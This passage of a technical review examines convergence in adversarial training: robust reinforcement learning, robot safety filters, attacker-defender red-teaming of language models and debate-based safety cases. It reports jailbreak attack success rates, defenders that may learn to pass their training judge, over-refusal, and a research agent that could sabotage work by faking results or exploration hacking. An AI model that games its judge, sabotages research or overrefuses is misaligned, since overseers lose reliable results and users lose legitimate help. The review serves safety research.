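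Equilibrium is harder to reach here than with an image generator, which trains against a fixed collection of real images. In RARL, the states that each player learns from depend on both policies, so a change in one player alters the other's training data. Estimates of how well each policy performs also come from a limited number of noisy runs. Neither player learns about states that the runs never reach, so a policy can keep serious weaknesses there. Adversaries later trained against Go programs exposed weaknesses of this kind.

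A strong adversary makes the last problem worse, because if it topples the robot in the first second of every run, the protagonist gets no practice at walking. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the states a simulated walker visited during ordinary RARL training and found many in which it was low, tilted and barely moving. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller.

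### Instability in a linear system

Alternating training can fail even without noise, neural networks or unexplored states. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, using exact gradients. The resulting games are not convex-concave, but under standard conditions every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, so if training converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

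In their one-dimensional example, x is the distance of a system from its target, u is the control and w is the disturbance. The state changes by

xₜ₊₁ = 2.7xₜ − 0.45uₜ − 0.15wₜ,

and each step costs x² + u² − 2.0736w². The controller minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for its effort.

Each player has a single weight, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Every step therefore multiplies the state by m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. If m is between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero, and the total cost from a starting point x₀ is

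J(K, L) = x₀²(1 + K² − 2.0736L²)/(1 − m²).

Outside that range, the system is unstable. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88, where m is 0.36.

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where m is 0.63 and the state shrinks quickly. As the adversary raises L towards 2.47, m rises towards 1 while the numerator of the cost stays above 9, so the cost grows without limit and the adversary has no best response. Zhang and colleagues found that the adversary's gradient steps led straight into the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

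Starting at K = −6.6 avoids this failure but allows another. The adversary now reaches its best response, L = −2.56. With L fixed there, the numerator becomes K² − 12.6. The controller can then raise K towards −2.92, where m reaches 1 and the numerator is about −4, so the total cost falls without limit. The controller benefits from driving the system towards instability because the fixed adversary's penalties grow faster than the controller's own costs. In this example, Zhang and colleagues gave each player 100 updates per turn. They warn that such long turns can destabilise the system even after a good start.

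The first start lacked robust stability, which in this example means that the adversary would lose more than it gains by making the system unstable. The table compares the two sides when the adversary is just strong enough to destabilize the system.

| K | m with no disturbance | L needed for instability | Gain, 1 + K² | Charge, 2.0736L² | Robustly stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 2.47 | 22.2 | 12.6 | No |
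| −5.50 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 5.15 | 31.2 | 55.1 | Yes |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | −4.87 | 44.6 | 49.1 | Yes |

The remedy is to start from a robustly stable K and nest the updates. For each value of K, the adversary trains to its best response. The controller then takes one limited step, and the adversary starts again. Zhang and colleagues prove that every K along the way is robustly stable and that training converges to the equilibrium. The guarantee is global, meaning it holds from any robustly stable start, however far from the equilibrium. In the example, taking the largest step the theorem allows moves K from −6.6 to −5.78, then −5.52, then −5.50.

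Larger systems have matrices in place of the coefficients, and a developer who knows these matrices can use a standard optimisation program to check whether a controller is robustly stable. Zhang and colleagues also describe ways to find a suitable starting point. In their example, even simultaneous updates converged from one such point, though the theorem covers only the nested scheme. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also studies global convergence in the linear-quadratic case, using the equivalence between risk-averse control and a game against a hypothetical adversary. None of these guarantees extends to a neural network that controls a walking robot, for which the developer normally has no such matrices.

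### Remedies for neural-network policies

Methods for larger problems either change how the players learn or restrain the adversary. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do both. Their protagonist moves first and uses a gradient that accounts for the adversary's response, as in the GAN method of Fiez and colleagues. The adversary maximises

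α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (best achievable return).

A third agent, trained in the same conditions, estimates the best achievable return. Suppose the adversary can block a road completely, so that every driver scores 0, or leave a narrow gap, where the protagonist scores 2 and a skilled driver scores 10. With α = 1, the adversary blocks the road, because 0 is worse for the protagonist than 2. With α = 0.5, the adversary's reward is 0 for blocking the road and 4 for leaving the gap, so it leaves the gap, which the protagonist can learn to drive through.

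A highway-merging experiment showed the same difference. An ordinary zero-sum adversary learned to block the main lane, and after about 20 iterations the protagonist's reward had fallen to its minimum and stayed there. With α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and move quickly to the far lane. It also scored higher than protagonists trained with a zero-sum adversary or with none when the other car's aggressiveness was raised or lowered. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the method beat the baselines mainly when the controls lagged by up to three steps. Setting α to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious and 0 left it fragile. The method's convergence guarantee is only local.

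*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the gradient steps so that training can escape bad stationary points. One example is f = θ²ω² − θω, where the protagonist chooses θ to maximise f and the adversary chooses ω to minimise it, both between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but the gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5. Gradient training that starts at (0.7, 0.87) and takes very small steps stops near (1, 0.5), where f is −0.25, even though the protagonist could raise f to 2 by jumping to θ = −2. Extragradient training also gets stuck in the small-step limit.

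With noise, the product θω falls on average over two steps from such a point. This does not prove convergence to (0, 0), because the product is zero along both axes. The noise is meant to sample policies from a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises over policies, but the algorithm returns a running average of the weights. The method outperformed gradient and extragradient baselines on eight simulated control tasks with altered body masses and friction. It also had a tuning advantage, since Kamalaruban and colleagues searched 24 exploration settings for it and six for the baselines.

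Reddi and colleagues' method, QARL, uses a curriculum to restrain the adversary early in training. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards policies for staying somewhat random. The adversary chooses each disturbance with probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the protagonist's expected return after that disturbance and α is a temperature. If one of two pushes lowers the return by 1 more than the other, the adversary picks it 73% of the time at α = 1 and over 99.99% of the time at α = 0.1. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it only while the protagonist's return stays above a threshold. On a maze task, a four-legged robot trained with QARL withstood winds four times as strong as those in training, but one trained with RARL did not.

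RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, restrains the adversary when the protagonist is already at risk by subtracting a risk score from the adversary's reward. The score rises when, for example, the robot is close to falling. RACER also changes the critics, the networks that estimate future returns. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Under attack, the two estimates can differ so widely that the lower one is far too low, so RACER adds a penalty on the difference between them.

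The percentages in the table are from Reddi and colleagues and show the change relative to SAC trained without an adversary. The other figures are returns reported by Wu and colleagues, with standard deviations over five runs. In both studies, "new adversary" means one trained against the frozen protagonist. CAT strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule, while Force Curriculum strengthens it according to the protagonist's progress.

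| Method | New adversary, 15 tasks | Altered physics, 15 tasks | New adversary, Walker | New adversary, Hopper | New adversary, Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 |
| Langevin sampling | −16.6% | +20.0% | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% | – | – | – |
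| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | – | – | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 |

QARL was the only method that improved on SAC in both of the tests by Reddi and colleagues. In the later results, plain RARL scored slightly higher than QARL on Walker and Hopper. RACER had the highest average on all three tasks, but five runs are too few to be confident in the ranking. It led QARL by 46 points on Walker, with a standard error of about 30, and by 45 points on Hopper, with a standard error of about 120. On a fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the two were almost equal (498.5 and 498.3).

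RACER's performance also varied erratically with the strength of its disagreement penalty. In one sensitivity test, the Walker score was 214 with no penalty, 264 with a weight of 10⁻⁴ and 205 with a weight of 10⁻³.

Restraining the adversary helps the protagonist learn, but it weakens the safety argument if the restraint remains. QARL lowers the temperature towards zero, which restores the original game. RACER and the method of Huang and colleagues keep an adversary that does not simply minimise the protagonist's return, so even a perfect equilibrium would not show how the protagonist performs in the worst case. Testing against an unrestrained adversary is therefore particularly important for these two methods.

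### Safety filters for robots

A safety filter watches a robot's normal controller and takes over only when the robot would otherwise be unable to avoid failure. To do this, it needs to know which states are still recoverable. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative once the robot has failed. Leaving aside any target that the robot has to reach, the worst-case margin V satisfies

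V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state)},

where u is the control and d is the disturbance. If V(x) is at least 0, some controller can keep the robot safe from x against every disturbance in the model. Numerical methods can solve this equation for systems with up to five or six state variables, but a four-legged robot may need 36.

Developers therefore train neural networks to approximate V and the two policies. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) says that naive training of such systems can oscillate severely. The earlier method ISAACS updates each player using only its own gradient, which can fail to converge or can settle at a poor solution. MAGICS trains the disturbance faster than the controller, and trains the critic that estimates V more slowly than both. The critic's gradient also accounts for how the other two will respond to its changes.

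Wang and colleagues prove only local convergence. Training almost surely converges to a suitable local equilibrium, if one exists, when it starts close enough and the disturbance learns fast enough relative to the controller. The proof also requires smooth objectives, learning rates that shrink at suitable speeds, and gradient errors that average to zero. It doesn't establish how close the start must be, or that randomly initialised networks are close enough. If the disturbance learns fast enough, stationary points that are not local equilibria also become unstable, much as in the idealised limit that Jin and colleagues studied.

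Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that proves convergence from any starting point when the maximising player's objective is strongly concave or meets a somewhat weaker condition. Neural-network policies don't generally meet either condition, and even if they did, training would still converge to a local equilibrium. Convergence also doesn't make the learned V accurate enough to certify a state as safe. In the SAC version, using the full critic gradient makes each step take about 10.5 times the usual computation. An approximation cuts this to 1.8 times, but its errors need not average to zero, which leaves a further gap between the theorem and this practical version.

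The experiments support MAGICS as a training method more than as a way to reach a global equilibrium. The table shows how often each controller kept a pendulum upright against each disturbance policy in 500 games per pairing. The reduced version omits the critic's special gradient, and the baseline omits it too and uses equal learning rates.

| Controller | MAGICS disturbance | Reduced version's disturbance | Baseline disturbance |
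|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Reduced version | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The MAGICS controller performed best against every disturbance, but it lost 32.6% of games against the reduced version's disturbance, compared with 21.2% against its own. Its training opponent could therefore have won 11.4 percentage points more games by switching to the reduced version's strategy, so the pair was not at a global equilibrium for win rate. Training used a reward rather than the win rate, which may explain part of the difference. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the MAGICS controller scored an average of 972 against its own disturbance, while the baseline controller scored 361 against that disturbance.

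Wang and colleagues also trained filters for a real four-legged robot, using simulated pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged on the robot from different angles. With the MAGICS filter, the robot stayed up for 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, but with the ISAACS filter it fell under weaker ones. This is encouraging, but a person pulling by hand does not apply the same forces twice and may not find the most damaging pull.

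### A penalty multiplier as the opponent

A safety limit can also take the opponent's role. In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy π maximises its expected reward R(π) while keeping an expected cost C(π), such as the number of near-collisions per run, at or below a limit. With a limit of 25, the game is

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of R(π) − λ(C(π) − 25).

The multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost. It rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it:

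λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − 25)).

QARL uses a multiplier of this kind to keep the protagonist's return above its threshold while the adversary becomes more rational.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly, for a reward of 50 and a cost of 10, or fast, for a reward of 80 and a cost of 40. Slow driving becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1. If λ starts at 0.95 and η is 0.01, the robot drives fast and exceeds the cost limit by 15, which raises λ to 1.10. It then switches to slow driving, which brings λ back to 0.95, and the cycle repeats.

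The average cost over the run is exactly 25, which meets the limit. The average reward is 65, the highest that any mixture of the two policies can reach within the limit. But half of the saved policies exceed the limit by 15, and a developer who ships the last one may get one of these. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes.

Last-iterate methods aim to make the final policy itself meet the limit. One approach adds a bonus for randomness, so that the policy changes gradually as λ changes. If the bonus is 3 times the policy's entropy, the robot drives fast with probability

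p = 1/(1 + exp(−(30 − 30λ)/3)).

Starting from λ = 0.95, successive policies have expected costs of 28.7, 26.0, 25.2 and 25.1. The last policy now converges, but its cost approaches the limit from above. A developer who may stop training early should therefore set a slightly stricter limit.

Optimistic updates, which converge on the game xy, can also achieve last-iterate convergence here without the bonus. When a problem is small enough to list every state and action, reward and cost are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. The game is then convex-concave in those frequencies, so last-iterate guarantees for such games can apply. Reward and cost are not linear in a neural network's weights, so the guarantees do not apply to deep reinforcement learning.

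In language-model alignment, the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can provide the smoothing. Let r(y) be the reward for an answer y, c(y) its harm score, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. For a fixed λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β).

There is exactly one such policy, and it changes smoothly with λ. Near the solution, each multiplier update therefore scales the error in λ by about 1 − ηVar(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the harm score under the current policy. The final policy converges if ηVar(c) is less than 2β. In the robot example, the variance is 225 and β is 3, so each update shrinks the error to a quarter of its size.

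This calculation assumes that the model reaches its best response before every change in the multiplier λ. Fine-tuning usually takes only a few gradient steps between changes, so the model lags behind λ and oscillation can return.

Even a perfectly converged policy can break the limit on individual runs. The robot's final policy drives fast in half of its runs, and those runs each have a cost of 40, although the expected cost is 25. If every run matters, the developer needs a different cost, such as 1 for each run that exceeds 25 and 0 otherwise. Limiting the average of that cost to 0.01 would allow at most 1% of runs to exceed 25.

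## Language models trained as attacker and defender

An attacking language model can send any text it can write, whereas a penalty multiplier is a single adjustable number. New kinds of prompts from the attacker change the defender's training data, and as the defender improves, different prompts earn the attacker a reward.

### One round of training

Each round of Self-RedTeam draws seed requests from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the requests drawn, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. After the defender answers, a judge, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. These labels set the rewards used to update both roles.

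The reward has one part for harm and one for refusal, plus extra terms for formatting and faithful rewriting. If each part is worth 1 and the extra terms are ignored, the main outcomes score as follows.

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Safe and not a refusal | 2 | −2 |
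| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Both roles share one set of weights, so Liu and colleagues compare each reward only with others earned in the same role, which they found critical. A likely reason is that once the defender wins most rounds, an average over both roles would make almost all of the defender's actions look good and almost all of the attacker's look bad.

### Reading a win rate near 100%

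Liu and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. During training, the defender's answers were almost all harmless, which they take as a sign that it was approaching equilibrium. In support, they cite a result about penalty methods: if the extra reward terms carry enough weight, the solution of the game they train on is close to the solution of the constrained game in their theorem. That result does not show whether training has found either solution.

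The win rate is also weak evidence. When Liu and colleagues trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts with no attacker, harmlessness became near-perfect even faster, which they attribute to overfitting. Because the curve looks the same with and without an opponent, it cannot show that two players have reached equilibrium.

The mix of prompts also inflates the defender's measured harmlessness. Only a quarter of the prompts are harmful requests that the attacker has rewritten. If the defender answered 10% of those unsafely and all other prompts safely, its harmlessness over the whole batch would still be 97.5%.

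The clearest evidence against the inference comes from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of single prompts written in advance. After training, the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, still gave unsafe answers to its adversarial prompts 54%, 49% and 37% of the time. WildGuard provided the training reward and also scored these answers, so a change of judge cannot explain the gap between training and benchmark results. An attacker able to write prompts of this kind would have done far better than the one in training, so the players were not close to equilibrium.

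X-Teaming's success rates of 62% to 80% on the same three models come from a test of only 50 harmful behaviours, so even the improvements are uncertain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, the number of behaviours for which the attack succeeded fell from 44 to 40.

Training against a live attacker helped on some tests. The table compares it with training on fixed prompts. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts gathered from the internet.

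| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, live attacker | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, live attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Training against a live attacker lowered attack success on WildJailbreak for every model but made almost no difference on DAN. The training seeds came from WildJailbreak's plain requests, so the attacker may have learned to produce prompts like those in WildJailbreak's adversarial set. Resistance to such prompts is useful but much narrower than resistance to every prompt.

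Training the defender alongside the attacker also kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Refusal as an easy way out

Refusing everything is much easier for a language model to learn than telling a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it. Under the rewards above, a defender that refuses everything receives 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages 1, half the maximum. If the attacker turned every harmless seed into a harmful request, the same defender would average the full 2. Rewarding the attacker for faithful rewriting therefore protects the defender from learning to refuse everything.

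This protection does not always work. In most versions of Self-RedTeam, both roles write out private reasoning before they act, but Liu and colleagues also trained versions without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the version without reasoning had the lowest attack success on WildJailbreak, at 2.4%, compared with 14.0% for the version with reasoning. But it complied with only 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, compared with 85.2%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two versions complied with almost the same share of these harmless prompts (94.8% and 95.5%), so the effect depends on the model.

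The same Llama model complied with 98.5% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a standard test for over-refusal, compared with 92.4% for the original model. An evaluator who ran only XSTest would have concluded that training had reduced over-refusal.

AdvGame, the system built by Paulus and colleagues, trains the defender to do something harder than refuse. The judge prefers whichever answer better steers the user towards safe, related information when the request is harmful, and whichever is more helpful when it is harmless.

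### Separate models, pairwise judging and averaged weights

In AdvGame, a separate attacker rewrites each seed as two different prompts, and the defender answers each prompt twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then uses those answers to compare the two prompts. The attacker and defender both learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to a reference model.

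The separate attacker avoids the problems of shared weights, but it is a second model to train and store.

Pairwise judging still provides a learning signal when the defender is already doing well. A judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe gives two safe refusals the same score, so the defender learns nothing from the difference between them. A pairwise judge picks one, although its choice is noise if the two are equally good.

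AdvGame also uses a running average of each model's weights to generate the training examples. If θ is a model's current weights and θ̄ their running average, then after each update,

θ̄ ← (1 − γ)θ̄ + γθ,

where γ is a small number. The current models can learn from these examples because DPO works with a labelled pair whichever model wrote it. Paulus and colleagues report that such off-policy training is significantly more stable than training each model only on its own latest output.

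Averaging does not stabilise every game. In the game xy, players that respond to a running average of each other's weights spiral outwards even with infinitely small steps, because each is reacting to the other's past weights. The benefit in AdvGame must therefore come from something else, perhaps less erratic training examples or the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Paulus and colleagues count off-policy training as an important advantage over group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that normally learns from the current model's own output. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and gives each the score

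advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO for both players in DACE and in their own rerun of MAGIC. The rerun came within 0.75 percentage points of MAGIC's published results. On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8%. DACE cut it to 6.8%, though that figure depends heavily on the judge.

These findings are compatible. AdvGame uses a different judge and payoff, and a method that is less stable than an alternative can still improve the defender. GRPO can also improve the defender while the attacker's range of attacks narrows, as happened in MAGIC.

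The formula suggests one reason for the narrowing. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If the attacker succeeds 2% of the time and GRPO samples four rewrites of each seed, about 92% of the groups will contain no success. So when its old attacks stop working, the attacker gets little training signal for finding a new kind.

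### Strategy collapse and adversarial forgetting

DACE rewards varied attacks and replays old ones because a narrowing attacker and a forgetful defender can make each other worse.

To measure the narrowing, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of prompt, which makes 120 cells. If p is the share of attacks in each cell and H(p) is its entropy, the attacker shows strategy collapse when

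H(p) / log 120 < τ,

with most of the attacks in a few cells. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. An attacker that uses all the cells equally has a ratio of 1, while one that uses only 12 of them equally has a ratio of 0.52.

The coverage reward encourages the attacker to fill cells that contain few attacks. The system keeps an archive of successful attacks, calculates how much a new attack would raise the archive's entropy, and divides this by the largest increase that any cell could give. Negative values count as zero. Suppose there were only four cells, holding 70, 20, 10 and 0 attacks. The reward for adding the next attack to each cell would be 0, 0.16, 0.30 and 1, respectively. Without the division, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew.

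A failed attack earns half the bonus. This reduction can have no effect in training, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all four rewrites fail and their other rewards are equal, halving every bonus leaves the advantages unchanged. When the defender resists almost everything, the attacker may therefore learn mainly to cover the grid.

The attacker labels its own attacks by cell, so it could give an attack the label of a neglected cell without changing the attack itself. Yu and colleagues checked the labels with a separate classifier, which agreed with the attacker's label 94.2% of the time at step 100 and 95.3% at step 300. This suggests that the attacker had not learned to mislabel its attacks.

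To measure forgetting, take the attacks that succeeded at step t₀ and let ASR(x, t) be the success rate of attack x against the defender at step t. The defender shows adversarial forgetting when

F(t₀, t) = average over x of [ASR(x, t) − ASR(x, t₀)]

exceeds a chosen tolerance. This definition is strict. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time at first, 5% after the defender has adapted and 40% later on. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but F is −20 percentage points, which does not count as forgetting.

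The replay pool is meant to prevent such losses. For each archived attack, it counts the attempts that drew an unsafe answer, s, and those that did not, f. The original attack counts as the first success, so s starts at 1 and f at 0. The estimated threat is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), which is 2/3 for a new entry. At the start of each round, both counts shrink by 10%, so older results matter less. The system then draws a random value for each attack from the distribution of its plausible threat levels and replays the 32 attacks with the highest values alongside 64 new ones. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but also retests those with little recent evidence.

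Yu and colleagues trained versions of DACE, each with one component removed. The warm start in the table is initial training that teaches the attacker to write attacks for named cells. The last column shows how often the attacks in each run's archive at around step 100 succeeded against that run's final defender.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | Grid cells in the archive at step 300 | Success of earlier attacks |
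|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |
| No coverage reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| No replay pool | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| No warm start | 30.1% | 95.0% | 9.7% |

Removing the coverage reward left the archive with an entropy of 2.49, the same as an even spread over about 12 cells. Removing the replay pool left coverage almost unchanged but made earlier attacks more than three times as successful. Without replay, attacks from around step 100 succeeded more often against the final defender than those from around step 300 (24.5% against 12.8%), as expected if the defender had forgotten earlier attacks.

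The full system trained on attacks from the same archive that the test uses, which weakens the evidence for replay. The runs also have different archives, and each row comes from a single run.

The last row matters most for anyone using these measures as a safety check. Without the warm start, coverage was high and earlier attacks rarely succeeded, but the defender was the weakest of the four on WildJailbreak and weaker than MAGIC's. Weak attacks can cover the grid, and a defender can resist earlier attacks because few of them were difficult.

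DACE's attacker was also less varied than its archive. In the last 15 training steps it reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's attacker, but the entropies of their attempts were close, at 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to attempts spread evenly over about 32 and 29 cells. DACE's attacker therefore still spent most of its attempts on a limited number of the cells it reached.

Any such grid also has far fewer cells than there are possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a limit of 2,048 tokens per prompt, an attacker can write 10^10,240 different prompts. A full cell shows that the attacker found at least one successful attack of that kind, but not how many others remain.

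### How a weak attacker lowers the success rate

Yu and colleagues report that each DACE attacker succeeded only 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender from the same round. A low success rate is ambiguous on its own, because the rate falls if the defender improves or the attacker gets worse.

MAGIC shows the second case. The table gives attack success on 600 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The first column of results is an average over four models that neither attacker had trained against.

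| Attacker | Four unseen models | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.46% | 10.50% | 10.33% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.88% | 7.67% | 4.00% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.33% | 3.83% | 3.67% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.46% | 15.00% | 4.50% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.71% | 16.33% | 5.33% |

Between steps 150 and 300, the MAGIC attacker's success against MAGIC's defender halved. Its average success on the unseen models fell by two thirds over the same period, to less than half that of an untrained model. The attackers from both steps apparently faced the same frozen defender, in which case the defender had not improved between the two measurements. A developer who saw only the attacker's success against the defender might wrongly conclude that the defender had become twice as safe.

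DACE's attacker kept improving against unseen models, so general weakness does not explain its low success against its own defender. Yu and colleagues conclude that the defender is strong. But in the top row of the table, the untrained attacker succeeded nearly twice as often against DACE's defender as the attacker trained against it. With 600 requests, a gap of 5 percentage points is about three times its standard error. DACE's attacker worked without its usual instructions in this test, which may have lowered its success rate. Even so, part of the defender's strength seems specific to the attacks it trained on.

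The untrained attacker also gives a simple check on equilibrium. In both systems, the trained attacker could have drawn more unsafe answers by going back to its untrained weights, so it was not playing a best response, at least if the payoff counted only unsafe answers. A fuller check compares attackers and defenders from different rounds, as systems such as CHASE do with a cross-play matrix.

DACE trained Qwen2.5-7B only on single prompts, but this gave the model some protection against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack. X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of 158 harmful behaviours before the training and still succeeded on 79.1% afterwards.

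### Judges, test protocols and model size

The judge in these games is a trained model, and the choice of judge can change the results as much as the training method does. DACE used Qwen3Guard as its training judge. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 6.8% when scored by Qwen3Guard, but 25.7% when scored by either WildGuard or GPT-4o.

Yu and colleagues also compared the judges on 320 harmful requests sent directly to the Qwen2.5-7B models, with no attacker.

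| Defender | Unsafe according to Qwen3Guard | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| DACE | 0.9% | 12.2% |

The judges' results diverged only after safety training. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's scores, from 1 to 5, can separate good defenders that a yes-or-no classifier rates as equally safe. This cannot be the whole explanation, because WildGuard also gives yes-or-no labels and labelled many more answers unsafe on WildJailbreak than Qwen3Guard. DACE's defender may have learned, in part, to write answers that its training judge passes. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. With WildGuard and GPT-4o as judges, attacks succeeded less often against DACE's defender than against MAGIC's in 22 of 24 comparisons.

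Results from different papers are hard to compare even for the same method. The next table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training, measured under two protocols. Liu and colleagues used the first, and the second is MAGIC's, which Yu and colleagues adopted.

| Test | First protocol, before | First protocol, after | Second protocol, before | Second protocol, after |
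|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 89.9% |

The two protocols use different judges for WildJailbreak and PAIR, and different numbers of behaviours for X-Teaming. Under a single protocol, DACE is ahead of Self-RedTeam on X-Teaming by nearly 11 percentage points, even though its 79.1% is close to the 80.0% that Liu and colleagues report for Self-RedTeam under the other protocol.

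All the defenders in these studies are small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters. DACE's average advantage over MAGIC against automated attacks was 4.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.9 on Qwen2.5-14B and 11.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues infer that a stronger starting model does not make their method redundant, but two sizes of one model family are too few to predict the result for a much larger model.

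## Debate training, where convergence is the first claim of the safety case

Debate is a training method for questions where the judge cannot, without help, understand an answer well enough to label it safe or unsafe. One model gives an answer and defends it, a second model attacks it, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Reinforcement learning rewards each model for winning, so the game is zero-sum.

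*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that submits a code change too large for the judge to review. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a call to a library, and the two end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

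The safety argument relies on incentives rather than on anyone comparing the answer with the truth. The claim is that honesty is the best strategy once both models play well, because a false answer loses to a good enough opponent. Before that point, a false answer can win because the opponent has not learned to refute it, and training then reinforces the false answer. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for convergence, because debate is meant for questions whose answers the evaluators don't know.

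### The four claims

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set this reasoning out as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is a research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

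1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim doesn't cover a model that is far from equilibrium, so the whole case depends on the first. Buhl and colleagues split the first claim into three parts: there is a pair of efficient models at an approximate global equilibrium, training has reached a local equilibrium, and that equilibrium is approximately global. The last three rows of the table belong to the third part.

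| What the developer must show | Evidence offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient equilibrium players exist | A proof about the debate protocol | A way to construct them |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | A threshold for either sign |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table | A result for gradient descent on neural networks |
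| Exploration hacking is the main way to end up elsewhere | None; they call this "mostly a hunch" | Evidence against ordinary bad local solutions |
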